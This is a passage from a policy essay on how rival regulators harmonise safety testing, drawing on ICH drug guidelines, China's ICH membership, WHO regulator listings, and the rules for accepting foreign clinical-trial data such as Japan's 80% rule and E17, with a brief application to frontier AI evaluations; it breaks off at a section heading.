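# Harmonising safety tests between rival regulators: precedents in medicine, nuclear power, aviation and telecoms, and their bearing on frontier AI

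## What regulators share when they harmonise safety testing

Harmonising safety testing means making two or more governments' technical requirements for a product the same or equivalent. Governments have harmonised tests for medicines, chemicals, aircraft, telephone networks and much else. Most of this work happens between countries on good terms, but China and Western states have also done a fair amount of it with each other. Governments usually do it to save time and money, since repeating a test in a second country often reveals nothing new.

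A safety regulator is the public body that decides whether a product may go on sale and can later withdraw it. For medicines this is the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) in China. The manufacturer normally runs the tests and pays for them. The regulator sets the requirements, reviews the results, inspects the factory, asks for more evidence if it isn't satisfied, and approves or rejects the product. Because it already spends most of its time judging evidence that others produced, accepting evidence from abroad extends an existing practice.

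### Standards, tests and certificates

A standard is an agreed written specification for making, measuring or managing something, and following it is voluntary. A regulation is law, and a company that ignores it can lose the right to sell. A standard might, for example, set out a test method for measuring how fast a tablet dissolves, specifying the volume and temperature of the water and the speed of the stirrer. If a regulation then barred the sale of any tablet that took longer than thirty minutes by that method, the standard would gain legal force with no change to its text. Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, a Brookings Institution study of standards policy, notes that what the international standards bodies publish is not binding in itself, but governments can adopt or adapt it into law.

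Somebody then has to apply the method and vouch for the outcome, a process called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a reference vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It separates steps that are run together in everyday speech. Testing determines a characteristic of the product by a set procedure. Inspection is an examination that may rely on the examiner's professional judgement. Somebody reviews whether the findings are adequate, and somebody decides whether the product meets the requirement. In certification, an independent third party issues a statement, called a certificate, that the product meets the requirement.

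Accreditation is a formal attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It covers the organisation that does the testing or certifying, so a buyer cannot use it to judge an individual product.

Finally, mutual recognition is an agreement in which each side accepts the other's certificates, inspections or test results as if they were its own. The term covers governments that accept each other's laboratory results as well as those that accept each other's drug approvals, though accepting approvals means giving up far more authority.

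### The four levels

Two regulatory systems can share four things, listed here from least to most trust required: the test method, the test data, the judgements made by each other's inspectors or assessors, and the final decision.

Take an invented blood-pressure tablet. Its maker has tested it in country A, won approval there, and now wants to sell it in country B. If the two countries share nothing, the maker starts again. Designing trials to B's rules takes 6 months and $5 million. Running them takes 36 months and $80 million. B's officials then need 12 months to inspect the factory and assess the file, at a cost of $5 million, and another 2 months and $1 million for the decision itself, which includes checking that the tablet really is the same one and that the label suits B's patients. (The figures are made up, and the steps run strictly one after another, which real ones do not.)

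| What B shares with A | What B still repeats | Cost in B | Months in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Design, trials, inspection and assessment, decision | $91 million | 56 |
| Method | Trials, inspection and assessment, decision | $86 million | 50 |
| Data | Inspection and assessment, decision | $6 million | 14 |
| Assessors' judgement | Decision | $1 million | 2 |
| Decision | Nothing | $0 | 0 |

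Nearly all the savings come at the second level. A shared method saves only $5 million by itself, but without it B could not use A's data. The last step, about which governments are most sensitive, saves the maker only $1 million and two months. These proportions depend on the product. Drug trials are expensive and reviewing them is comparatively cheap; if tests were cheap and inspections long, the largest saving would come at a different level. Repeating a trial also puts a second group of patients through an experiment whose result is already known.

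All four levels exist in practice. In its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) gives the common use of ISO standards as an example of convergence, the movement of two regulatory systems toward the same practice. Convergence can be complete at one level before it has begun at the next. The IMDRF cautions that aligning requirements does not commit regulators to accepting each other's decisions.

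The clearest case of shared data is in chemicals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one adhering country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and principles of Good Laboratory Practice, every other adhering country must accept the data. Both are necessary, because a common method does little to reassure a foreign regulator who doubts that the laboratory kept honest records. Each government still draws its own conclusion about the chemical. The OECD's case study of the system lists seven full adherents from outside the organisation, including India and Brazil but not China.

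At the assessor level, medical device regulators share audits through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. An approved organisation audits a manufacturer once, and the participating regulators use that audit for their own requirements. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority similarly offers a shorter product review for a device that one of its recognised foreign regulators has already approved. The manufacturer submits proof of that approval and summarised technical documents, but the authority can ask for more and makes the final decision. Aviation authorities call this kind of shortened second review validation. At the fourth level, a regulator accepts the foreign decision itself, with little or no review of its own. IMDRF's example is mutual recognition between the Australian and British regulators.

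Regulators do not have to move through these levels in order. IMDRF notes that a regulator can rely on a foreign assessment without prior harmonisation, and a small country may accept a large one's approvals without asking for anything in return.

### Why the higher levels need more trust

Suppose A has made a mistake, or lied. What does B have in hand that would let it find out?

If the two regulators share only a method, B still has results from its own laboratories. Sharing the method discloses little, because such methods are generally public, and commits B to little, because B can run the test and still reject the product. If they share data, B loses its independent measurement, but its statisticians can reanalyse the numbers, look for the patterns that fabrication tends to leave, and ask for the original records. If they share assessors, B has a report of what the inspector noticed.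 B cannot use it to examine parts of the factory the inspector missed, and has no procedure for repeating the inspector's professional judgement. If they share the decision, B has only a certificate, which gives it almost nothing to check.

The fourth level also differs in accountability. When A's regulator approves a bad drug, patients in B take it but cannot vote out A's government, and B's regulator gets the blame for a judgement it never made. Officials therefore prefer to talk of reliance, which means giving real weight to a foreign assessment while deciding for oneself. Under IMDRF's definition, the relying authority "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for its decisions. Even so, APACMed (2026), the Asia-Pacific trade association for medical technology companies, which favours more reliance, reports a fear among governments that it dilutes national decision-making authority.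 That fear is well founded when regulators share decisions but much weaker when they share only data, since a government that accepts foreign data can still assess them itself and refuse approval.

### Divergent systems and rival systems

So far we have assumed that A and B wish each other no harm. Systems that have different rules but are not hostile to each other are divergent. Kerry's comparison of how three powers write standards illustrates how widely such rules can differ. In the United States, industry leads through many voluntary bodies, and the government mostly acts as a convener. In the European Union, the Commission can request standards that override national ones. In China, state agencies and ministries direct the work under the leadership of the Communist Party and organise companies to carry it out. Such differences make harmonisation harder, but patient negotiation and good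 legal work can overcome many of them.

Rival systems are those in which each side fears the other's gain. In the tablet example, A's manufacturer saves $85 million if B accepts A's data. If B is merely divergent, it asks only whether the data are sound. A rival B also wonders what the manufacturer will do with the $85 million, and what A's inspectors might learn while inspecting a factory on B's soil. An arrangement that would leave both countries better off can still fail because each compares its own gain with the other's, which political scientists call a concern with relative gains.

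Accreditation is also less useful between rivals. ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines independence as freedom from the control of another person or organisation, and gives the example of a testing body that is independent of the product's provider. This addresses the usual worry that the manufacturer has pressured the laboratory. A rival worries about pressure from the laboratory's government, which a certificate of impartiality toward the manufacturer does not rule out.

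The same two countries can be divergent in one field and rivals in another. The United States and China, for example, might merely differ over a blood-pressure tablet but compete seriously over a telephone network. Where to draw the line is disputed. The American standards strategy reserves a leading role for the federal government where national security is at stake, and Kerry argues for reading "national security" narrowly to avoid what he calls a "standardization arms race".

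### What world trade law requires

China, the United States and the European Union all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and are bound by its rules, even when they are rivals or their regulations diverge. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) is meant to stop governments from using product rules as disguised protection for their own industries. Members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to pursue a legitimate aim such as health or national security.

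The duty to accept foreign test results is weaker. An importing government must accept the results of another member's conformity assessment "whenever possible", even where the procedures differ, provided it is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. It may first want to discuss whether the foreign laboratories are competent, and accreditation counts as evidence that they are. The agreement encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition but does not require them to conclude it. The legal pressure is therefore strongest for common requirements and methods, and weakens progressively for data, assessors and decisions. The agreement also applies only to goods, and WTO members have never settled whether software delivered over a network is a good.

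The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the older treaty on trade in goods, has a security exception. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The TBT Agreement has no clause that broad, though it lists national security among the legitimate aims of regulation and lets governments withhold information on security grounds. In its *U.S. First Written Submission* (2021), the US Trade Representative argued that the GATT exception also applies to the TBT Agreement. The case concerned an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry a label naming China as their origin.

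*United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, a scholarly note on the case, reports that governments had kept the meaning of security exceptions out of multilateral litigation for almost seventy years. The WTO dispute panel (2022) concluded that the GATT exception is "not entirely" self-judging, so a government cannot put a measure beyond review just by invoking security. But the panel made no finding on Hong Kong's claim under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because it had decided the case on other grounds, and how far the exception reaches remained unsettled. The United States then appealed to an Appellate Body that had no sitting members, which left the ruling without legal force. In practice, a government that cites security when it refuses a rival's test results has little to fear from a WTO challenge.

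### Why the question arises for frontier AI

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, for unsafe behaviour or for weak safeguards. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is a network of institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). People ask whether the two sides could share an evaluation because a dangerous model can cause harm outside the country that built it, and a standard that one of the leading AI powers ignores covers only part of the danger. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed a separate US–China track for standards, alongside one for like-minded states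 and one open to the whole world. For the US–China track, it suggested modest standards that foster mutual trust and set a safety baseline, such as plans for incident response and recovery. It left safety thresholds for frontier models to the like-minded states. In the tablet example, this would mean agreeing on part of the method without exchanging any data.

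## How the ICH writes common drug-testing rules and how China joined

The shared test methods for medicines come largely from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and drug companies write technical guidelines together. The regulators and research-based drug industries of the United States, the European Union and Japan founded it in April 1990, when each market still had its own requirements. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*, the most urgent problem was stability data, the evidence that a drug keeps its quality in storage. A company that had stored and tested its tablets to American rules might have to repeat the work for Japan.

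Differing rules also meant that companies used more animals in tests. ICH guidelines later shortened long-term toxicity studies in non-rodents from twelve months to nine. They let companies replace a two-year cancer test on at least 500 ordinary mice with a six-month test on fewer than half as many genetically modified mice.

By mid-2021 the ICH had produced 67 guidelines. The first letter of each guideline's code gives its subject: Q for manufacturing quality, S for safety tests in animals and the laboratory, E for efficacy (in practice, clinical trials), and M for topics that span more than one of these.

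For its first 25 years the ICH was a conference with a steering committee and no legal existence of its own. On 23 October 2015 it became a non-profit association under Swiss law. Lindström-Gommers, the chair of its new Assembly, wrote in *ICH Reform* (2016) that the aims were to separate regulators more clearly from the industry they regulate, make the ICH more open, bring in more regulators from outside the founding regions, and depend less on industry money. The ICH had 8 members and 2 observers in 2015. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

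### From proposal to national rule

All members belong to the Assembly, which adopts guidelines, admits new members and can change the association's rules. A smaller Management Committee handles money and administration, supervises the working groups and recommends topics. The founders, along with Canada and Switzerland, sit on it permanently, and the Assembly elects up to four more regulators and two more industry associations.

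Any member or observer may propose a topic, once a year. If the Assembly accepts it, a small group writes a concept paper setting out the problem and the limits of the work, and an expert working group takes over. FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), an internal manual of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains who sits in these groups. Each founding regulator must take part and may send two experts, while other members may generally send one or none. The guideline then goes through five steps:

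1. The experts agree on a draft, and the lead expert for each organisation signs it.
2. The whole Assembly, industry included, approves the technical text. The regulators alone then endorse it as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft at home and collects comments. The experts revise the text and sign again.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own procedures.

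A recent example is an annex to E6, the guideline on running clinical trials. The annex covers trials conducted partly outside clinics or with data from routine care. The ICH issued the draft in November 2024 and adopted the final text in June 2026. Eglovitch (2026) reported no major changes from the draft in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, though the final text adds that a participant can give informed consent over a video call.

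By the fifth step a regulator can change very little of the text. The FDA's manual allows only minor editorial changes when the agency publishes a guideline in the United States, because anything more would need new approval from every party. Regulators therefore have to raise objections during drafting. The FDA has its own scientists, and where necessary its lawyers, review the drafts before its experts sign at the first and third steps.

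The Assembly normally decides by consensus but can vote if consensus fails. Only the regulators may vote on adopting a guideline, so industry cannot block the rules it helps to write. The regulators secured this final say in 2012, before the wider reform. They can also vote on which topics to take up, though as of 2021 they had never needed to.

Officials writing in the anniversary volume attribute this record partly to week-long meetings twice a year, with evening caucuses and well-timed coffee breaks. Anniversary volumes tend to favour their subject, but the explanation is plausible. The subject matter probably helped too, because data from old studies can largely settle whether a twelve-month toxicity study reveals anything that a nine-month study misses, regardless of what the governments think of each other.

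### What a regulator must do to join

Observers may attend the ICH Assembly but have no vote and no duties. To apply for full membership, a regulator must have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years, appointed experts to working groups, and implemented three guidelines, which the ICH calls Tier 1. The ICH sorts the remaining guidelines by how soon it expects a new member to implement them.

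| Tier | Guidelines | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 (stability testing), Q7 (manufacture of active ingredients), E6 (good clinical practice) | Before applying |
| 2 | E2A and E2D (safety reports before and after approval), E2B (electronic reports of individual cases), M1 (a shared medical dictionary), M4 (a common layout for applications) | Within five years, to a plan with milestones |
| 3 | All the others | As soon as possible |

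Tier 1 covers the basic evidence about a drug: whether it stays stable in storage, whether the factory makes its active ingredient properly, and whether the people running the trial protected the participants and kept proper records. Tier 2 mostly standardises the format of information. M4, the Common Technical Document, lets a company arrange one application file for several regulators. M1, a dictionary called MedDRA, gives regulators the same term for the same side effect.

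### China's route to membership

China's regulator used ICH texts for years before joining. Pink Sheet's *Innovation The Big Winner As China Joins ICH* traces this to 2010, when the agency issued guidelines on the Common Technical Document. The agency used an ICH format for periodic safety reports in 2012 and drew on an ICH viral safety guideline for its stem cell rules in 2015. It had also taken part in the ICH's Global Cooperation Group, a forum for authorities outside the founding regions. At that stage, China could choose which ICH texts to apply but had no vote on any of them.

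Meanwhile, companies in China often waited three to five years just for permission to start a trial, and a foreign drug had to reach mid-stage trials abroad before anyone could apply to test it in China. In 2015 the government began to reform drug review, and the regulator started checking whether the trial data in pending applications were genuine. *Evolving China's Regulatory System in Alignment with ICH* (Tong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes that followed. From March 2016 a drug counted as innovative only if it had not been approved anywhere in the world, whereas the previous rule required only that it had not been launched in China. Generics, which are copies of existing drugs, now had to match the original in efficacy as well as quality. The regulator also began re-evaluating generics already on sale, and a product that failed could lose its licence at the next renewal.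 A revised drug law in 2019 consolidated these changes and gave reviewers 60 working days to decide on an application to run a trial.

China was already rewriting its rules when it applied to join the ICH, so not all of the later improvements can be attributed to membership. But membership gave the reform an outside timetable that later officials would find awkward to abandon.

The Assembly voted to admit the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), as the NMPA was then called, at its meeting in Montreal in May and June 2017, according to minutes reported by RAPS (2017), the professional society for regulatory staff. The CFDA became the eighth regulator among 14 members. On 1 February 2018 it began to adopt its first five guidelines, listed in GaBI Online's *China adopts ICH guidelines and collaborates with UK* (2018). These were the five Tier 2 guidelines, which the ICH gives a new member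 five years to apply. Adoption was a little slower than it looks, since at first the Common Technical Document applied only to certain kinds of product. Tong and colleagues date the document's adoption for chemical drugs to June 2020.

At a meeting in Kobe in June 2018, the Assembly elected China, Singapore and South Korea to the Management Committee. It re-elected China in 2021.

At the Kobe meeting, the ICH also admitted Taiwan's regulator as a full member, under the name "TFDA, Chinese Taipei" (ICH, 2018). The regulator had followed the usual route to membership: it had belonged to the Global Cooperation Group and was an observer by October 2016, when China was not yet on the list of observers. The arrangement was easier because the ICH's governmental members are mostly drug regulators, so admitting one does not require anybody to say whether Taiwan is a state, and because Taiwan already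 competes at the Olympics as "Chinese Taipei". The ICH's press release does not describe how China's regulator, by then a full member, responded to the application, but both regulators have since sat in the same Assembly.

### What China wanted and what it gave up

On joining, the CFDA said it wanted foreign drugs to reach the Chinese market faster and Chinese drug companies to become more innovative and competitive (Hale, *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines*). These two aims conflict, at least for a while. Slides on the Chinese reforms at an FDA workshop (2017) listed "timely and efficient introduction" of drugs to China for multinational companies and "Survival of the fittest" for domestic ones.

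China might accept that to help its companies export. A Chinese company that follows ICH guidelines in its tests can prepare much the same file for regulators in Washington or Brussels as for China's own, while one that follows only Chinese rules can sell its product only in China. Dan Zhang, who ran a contract research company in Beijing, told Pink Sheet that joining the ICH felt like joining the World Trade Organization a second time. He had a commercial interest in more trials, but the comparison is apt because in both cases China exposed its weak firms to foreign competition in return for better access abroad for its strong ones.

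China mainly gave up much of its control over the text of its own rules. It committed to apply more than 60 guidelines that the founding members had largely written, with little freedom to amend them at home. It also lost the option of using China-specific testing requirements to protect local producers, or at least of doing so quietly.

The other members gave up little. China received one vote, and they took on no obligation to accept Chinese trial results, inspections or approvals. In exchange, China, which supplies much of the world's pharmaceutical raw material, agreed to follow the common rules. BioPharm International's *China Joins ICH Global Harmonization Efforts* (2017) quotes Theresa Mullin, an FDA official who also held a senior post at the ICH, welcoming China's membership as "a significant milestone". Of the four levels, the members had agreed to share the test method but none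 of the levels above it.

### Adoption on paper and in practice

The ICH cannot punish a member that adopts a guideline and then ignores it, but it does have a survey of whether members follow its guidelines. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British research organisation, ran a pilot among companies in 2017 and then full rounds that questioned both regulators and companies. The first two full rounds each included about 30 companies.

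The survey divides compliance into three stages. A guideline counts as implemented when the regulator declares it has finished the process, usually by publishing the text. Implementation is adequate if the regulator made no changes, or only justified ones that add no burden. Adherence means the regulator consistently applies the guideline in its daily work. The survey asks companies as well as regulators, which provides some check on the regulators' own declarations.

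Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, reported that implementation of the five Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. Tier 3 implementation rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, an increase the surveyors attributed to Brazil, China and Turkey. Companies' impressions generally agreed with what the regulators had declared.

These percentages pool all the regulators surveyed, so none is specific to China. Three of the ten member regulators in the 2024 round (those of Britain, Egypt and Mexico) had not yet become members in mid-2021, so part of the rise may reflect the change in membership. Regulators also have a reason to overrate themselves, because the ICH uses the results to decide who may stand for the Management Committee.

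The companies' answers correct for some of this, but companies mostly notice what costs them money. A regulator that demanded an unnecessary study would lose marks for adequacy, while one that followed every guideline but failed to spot invented patient records might do very well. The survey is therefore a poor way to judge whether to trust the regulator that enforces the requirements, though it measures decently whether those requirements have converged.

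The strongest claim about China comes from *China's Evolving Role*, an October 2025 article by Zhang and Xiao, who work for multinational drug companies in China. They write that the NMPA "has fully adopted all 71 ICH guidelines" and takes part in 45 working groups. They also report that reviewing an application to test an innovative drug took 14 months in 2012 and a median of 30 working days in 2023. But 2012 was three years before the domestic reform and five before China joined the ICH, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

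A guideline can also count as adopted while it is still being phased in. Q12, which covers managing changes to a drug's manufacture after approval, took effect in China in August 2023 with a two-year transition period. Some local requirements remain outside the ICH system. Tong and colleagues explain that every drug approved in China must meet the national drug standards, including the Chinese Pharmacopoeia, the official book of specifications. The company that holds a drug's licence and the factory that makes it must also be either both in China or both outside it. A foreign company can follow all 71 guidelines and still have China-specific work to do, and many foreign drugs still reach China years after their first approval elsewhere.

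Other members besides China have reservations too. Pink Sheet's *EU Pharma Slams ICH Proposal For Selective Adoption Of Quality Guideline* describes a draft of Q12 that would have let any member adopt only some parts. European drug companies objected strongly, because partial adoption would bring back the differences that the ICH exists to remove. Members that adopt a guideline in full must also put each new version into effect at home. E6, which every applicant must apply before joining, is now in its third revision.

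### Why membership did not make a regulator trusted

For some years, ICH membership was treated as a sign that a drug regulator was reliable. International agencies that buy medicines for poorer countries needed to know which regulators' approvals they could trust, and they called such regulators "stringent". In 2008 the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, published a definition of the term based on ICH membership, and the World Health Organization (WHO) used the concept too. This meant the agencies did not have to evaluate regulators themselves, and it worked well enough while the members were the United States, the European Union and Japan.

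ICH membership stopped working as the test of a stringent regulator once the ICH opened to new members. WHO's *Clarification with Respect to a Stringent Regulatory Organization* (2016) limited the term "stringent" to regulators that had been ICH members or observers before 23 October 2015, when the reformed association was founded. It also included the regulators of four countries (Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) that had legally binding mutual recognition agreements with an ICH member. Regulators that joined the ICH later would get a vote on its guidelines but would not count as stringent.

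The WHO issued its note nine months before China's admission, and the cut-off also excluded Brazil and South Korea, so it was probably not a response to China. The WHO then set out to replace the definition. By September 2017 it was asking for comments, and the European industry association, a founding member of the ICH, thought that a review "makes sense", according to Pink Sheet's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*. Member states had asked for a status based on evaluation instead of ICH membership, according to slides from the WHO (2024).

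WHO (2021) sets out the replacement, called a WHO-listed authority. Regulators volunteer for assessment, but must first reach at least level three of four on the WHO's maturity benchmark, the level for a stable and well-functioning system. Assessors then examine how consistently a regulator performs particular functions, such as inspecting factories or authorising drugs, and the WHO lists it only for the functions and products on which it passes. By December 2025 every formerly "stringent" regulator had moved to the new system, and the list had grown to 41 authorities, according to a WHO announcement reprinted by the Indonesian website Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan.

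China was not on the list that the WHO (2025) published in July 2025, eight years after it joined the ICH. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, a temporary register of regulators that have yet to complete the new evaluation, includes the NMPA for vaccines but not for medicines. The NMPA earned that place through the WHO's assessment of its vaccine regulation, not through its ICH membership. The evaluation process is voluntary and slow, so China's absence from the July list does not show that it regulates medicines badly. In *Strengthening China’s medical products regulatory system*, the WHO's office in China describes the NMPA as working towards a listing.

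Membership still has some value as a shortcut, however. For medical devices, where the new evaluations have not yet begun, the WHO (2026) drew up a transitional list partly from the management committee of the IMDRF, the device regulators' forum. The list includes China and Russia. It is due to expire five years after the WHO publishes its guidance on evaluating device regulators.

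## When a regulator accepts clinical trial data from the other country

Drug regulators that share test methods save little until they also accept each other's data. The obstacles to this are scientific as well as political, because a trial can be honest, well run and fully compliant with ICH guidelines but still poorly predict how the drug will affect patients in another country.

ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (E5, 1998) divides the possible reasons a drug might act differently in another country into two kinds. Intrinsic factors are genetic and physiological. For example, if a liver enzyme that clears the drug works slowly in many people in one country, the same tablet leaves more of the drug in their bodies. Extrinsic factors are cultural and environmental, and include how doctors diagnose the disease and what else they prescribe for it. E5 calls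 both kinds "ethnic factors", which is a little misleading because prescribing habits have little to do with ethnicity.

### Bridging studies

Before E5, regulators often asked companies to repeat all or much of the foreign research locally. E5 is based on the premise that this is unnecessary. The regulator first checks whether the foreign data meet its own requirements, including what the drug should have been compared with. If they do, it may ask only for the extra evidence it needs to judge whether the results apply to its own population. A local study that supplies this evidence is called a bridging study.

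Whether a drug needs a bridging study depends partly on its chemistry. A drug is more likely to behave differently across populations if the enzyme that clears it varies genetically, or if a small change in dose produces a large change in effect. It is less likely to if the body excretes it unchanged and a wide range of doses is safe. If such a drug is used in two countries with similar medical practice, E5 allows the regulator to waive the bridging study. In intermediate cases, a short study of a marker such as blood pressure may be enough. When the type of drug is new to the country, or doctors there treat the disease differently, the company will usually have to run a controlled clinical trial.

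If the bridging study shows that local patients need a different dose, the regulator can often still use the foreign data with the dose adjusted. Testing safety can require more patients than testing efficacy. E5 estimates that about 300 patients are needed to assess a serious side effect that affects 1% of patients. In a group that size, the chance that no one has the side effect is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

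E5 also allows a regulator with little experience of approving drugs on foreign data to ask for a bridging study even when the drug is insensitive to ethnic factors. The ICH hoped that such requests would become rarer as regulators gained experience. Until then, a regulator that merely distrusts foreign data can ask for the same study as one that has a scientific reason to doubt them.

### Japan's 80% rule

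A bridging study usually starts after the main trials abroad have finished, so the country that asks for it gets the drug late. By 2007 Japan was waiting several years longer than other countries for many new drugs. Its health ministry (MHLW) wanted companies to include Japanese patients in multi-regional trials, which follow a single protocol in several countries at once and pool the results. It was hard to decide how many Japanese patients such a trial needed. Requiring enough to prove the drug's effect from the Japanese data alone would have meant running a complete Japanese trial inside the global one.

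MHLW's *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007) offered two methods as examples. Under Method 1, the trial should have at least an 80% chance of showing an effect in Japanese patients greater than a chosen fraction of the effect in the whole trial. The ministry generally recommended a fraction of one half or more.

Suppose a blood-pressure tablet lowers pressure by 5 points more than a placebo, in Japan and everywhere else, and individual results have a standard deviation of 15 points. A trial would need about 190 patients on the tablet and 190 on the placebo to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance (90% power). If the trial were repeated many times, the measured effect would vary with a standard error of about 1.54 points.

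If a fraction *f* of the patients are Japanese, the effect measured in Japan has a standard error of 1.54/√*f*, which is larger than the overall effect's because fewer people are measured. The rule is met when the Japanese effect minus half the overall effect is above zero.

- On average this difference is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points.
- Its standard deviation is 1.54 × √(1/*f* − 3/4). The 3/4 comes off because the Japanese patients also count towards the overall result, so the two figures tend to rise and fall together.
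- A normally distributed quantity has an 80% chance of being above zero when its average is 0.84 standard deviations above zero.
- So 2.5 must equal 0.84 × 1.54 × √(1/*f* − 3/4). That makes 1/*f* about 4.46, and *f* about 22.4%.

The trial therefore needs about 85 Japanese patients out of 380, or 22.4%. The 5 and the 15 don't affect this share, because a larger effect or less variation would shrink the whole trial and the Japanese group in proportion. Darchy and Quan (2010), in *Assessment of consistency of treatment effects in MultiRegional Clinical Trials (MRCTs)*, derived the general formula and got the same percentage. The share falls to 18.7% if the trial has 95% power, and rises to 44.5% if Japanese patients must show 70% of the overall effect instead of half. The ministry's estimate was about 20%.

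The rule is a fairly weak test. A drug that works equally well everywhere fails it one time in five. If the tablet worked as described elsewhere but did nothing in Japan, it would still pass about one time in four. These error rates result from using 85 patients instead of 380.

Method 2 requires only that every region show some benefit, again with a probability of at least 80%. The ministry estimates that a trial with three regions and 90% power would then need about 15% of its patients from Japan.

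### What E17 changed

Method 1 works well if only Japan uses it. If five countries each required 22.4% of the patients, their shares would add up to 112%. With fewer countries, the chance that every region passes can already be uncomfortably low. Darchy and Quan looked at a trial with three equal regions and a drug that works identically in all of them. Even when each region had to show only a third of the overall effect, all three passed just 76% of the time.

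The ICH dealt with this in E17, its guideline on multi-regional trials, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published as *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials* (2017). E17 defines consistency as "a lack of clinically relevant differences" between regions, which leaves the matter to medical judgement rather than a fixed ratio. It lists five ways to divide patients among regions. Japan's Method 1 is an example of one, which E17 calls impractical if many regions in a trial require it. E17 also advises against setting a fixed minimum number of patients per region without a scientific reason. It recommends a compromise between enrolling patients where the disease is common and enrolling equal numbers in every region.

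E17 also lets a company pool regions, or similar groups of patients in different regions, if it justifies this in advance. The guideline gives Canada and the United States as an example of regions that could be pooled. Pooling could also let Japan's regulator draw on results from Chinese and Korean patients when a trial has few Japanese ones.

The older rule is still used as a planning tool. PhRMA (2022), the American drug industry's association, presented a survey of companies' experience in Japan in which pooled regions drew questions in only 8 cases, down from 20 two years earlier. But in five of the eight, the companies were told to use Method 1 or 2. *RegionSizeR* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes software for planning regional patient numbers on the same principle as Method 1. According to *Regional consistency evaluation and sample size calculation under two MRCTs* (Qing, Ren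 and colleagues, 2024), the Japanese and Chinese regulators both still require evidence that the effect in their own region is consistent with the overall effect.

### China's rules for foreign data

China used to make it hard for foreign companies to include Chinese patients early. From 2014, a company that had already tested an imported drug in China as part of a multi-regional trial had to complete another round of application and approval. *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* (Su, Liu et al., 2022) reports that this step was widely seen as pure bureaucracy.

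The regulator abolished it on 10 October 2017. *New clinical trial regime will substantially speed up drug registration process*, a note on the decision by the law firm CMS, lists the other changes. Companies could now run even the first phase of a multi-regional trial in China, unless the product was a vaccine. They could apply for approval as soon as the trial ended. New chemical drugs and innovative biological drugs no longer needed approval abroad first.

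In July 2018 the regulator issued principles for data from trials outside China. The data must be "complete, correct, true and traceable", in the translation given in CMS's *China issue the rule of accepting overseas clinical trial data of drugs*, and the company must submit all of its foreign trial data, not a selection. CMS's *China National Drug Administration issues guiding principles* sets out how the regulator then sorts them:

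| Outcome | Condition | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Reliable data that support the drug's safety and efficacy, with no ethnic factors that affect either | No further trial |
| Partly accepted | The same, but some ethnic factors do affect safety or efficacy | Discuss them with the regulator and run specific trials to address them |
| Refused | Serious defects in truthfulness, completeness, accuracy or traceability, or data that cannot support an evaluation | Run trials in China |

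China's regulator makes an exception for critical and rare diseases and for children's medicines. Where China has no effective treatment, the regulator may conditionally accept data from the middle row and collect more evidence once the drug is on sale.

Whether a case falls in the first or second row depends on ethnic sensitivity analysis. *Evolving drug regulatory landscape in China* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a review by AstraZeneca staff, explains that this usually means comparing how the drug moves through the bodies of Chinese and non-Chinese people. Early in development a company can use laboratory results, published literature or data from other Asian patients, and later it can use data from Chinese patients. The analysis lets the company settle a specific doubt, such as whether Chinese patients clear the drug more slowly, with a small study instead of repeating the whole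 programme.

The regulator has not always followed the principles. They cover foreign studies showing that a generic delivers the same amount of drug to the blood as the original, but Tang and colleagues found that the regulator still asked foreign companies to repeat such studies in Chinese volunteers. The scientific case for repeating them is weak. Every volunteer in the standard design takes both products, so a trait that changes how the body handles the drug should affect both about equally.

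A Chinese guideline of February 2026 on weighing benefit and risk in multi-regional trials builds on E17. According to Cisema's *NMPA CDE Issues MRCT Benefit-Risk Assessment Guideline* (2026), a consultancy's summary, the guideline does not require Chinese data before the main trial begins. A company without such data should still assess whether body weight or enzyme differences could change the drug's effect in Chinese patients. The guideline adopts E17's definition of consistency and sets no single formula for the Chinese share of patients, but it warns that a trial which succeeds globally may count for little in China if it enrolled too few Chinese patients. When Chinese results differ from those elsewhere, the company should examine possible causes, including chance.

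### How far the delays fell

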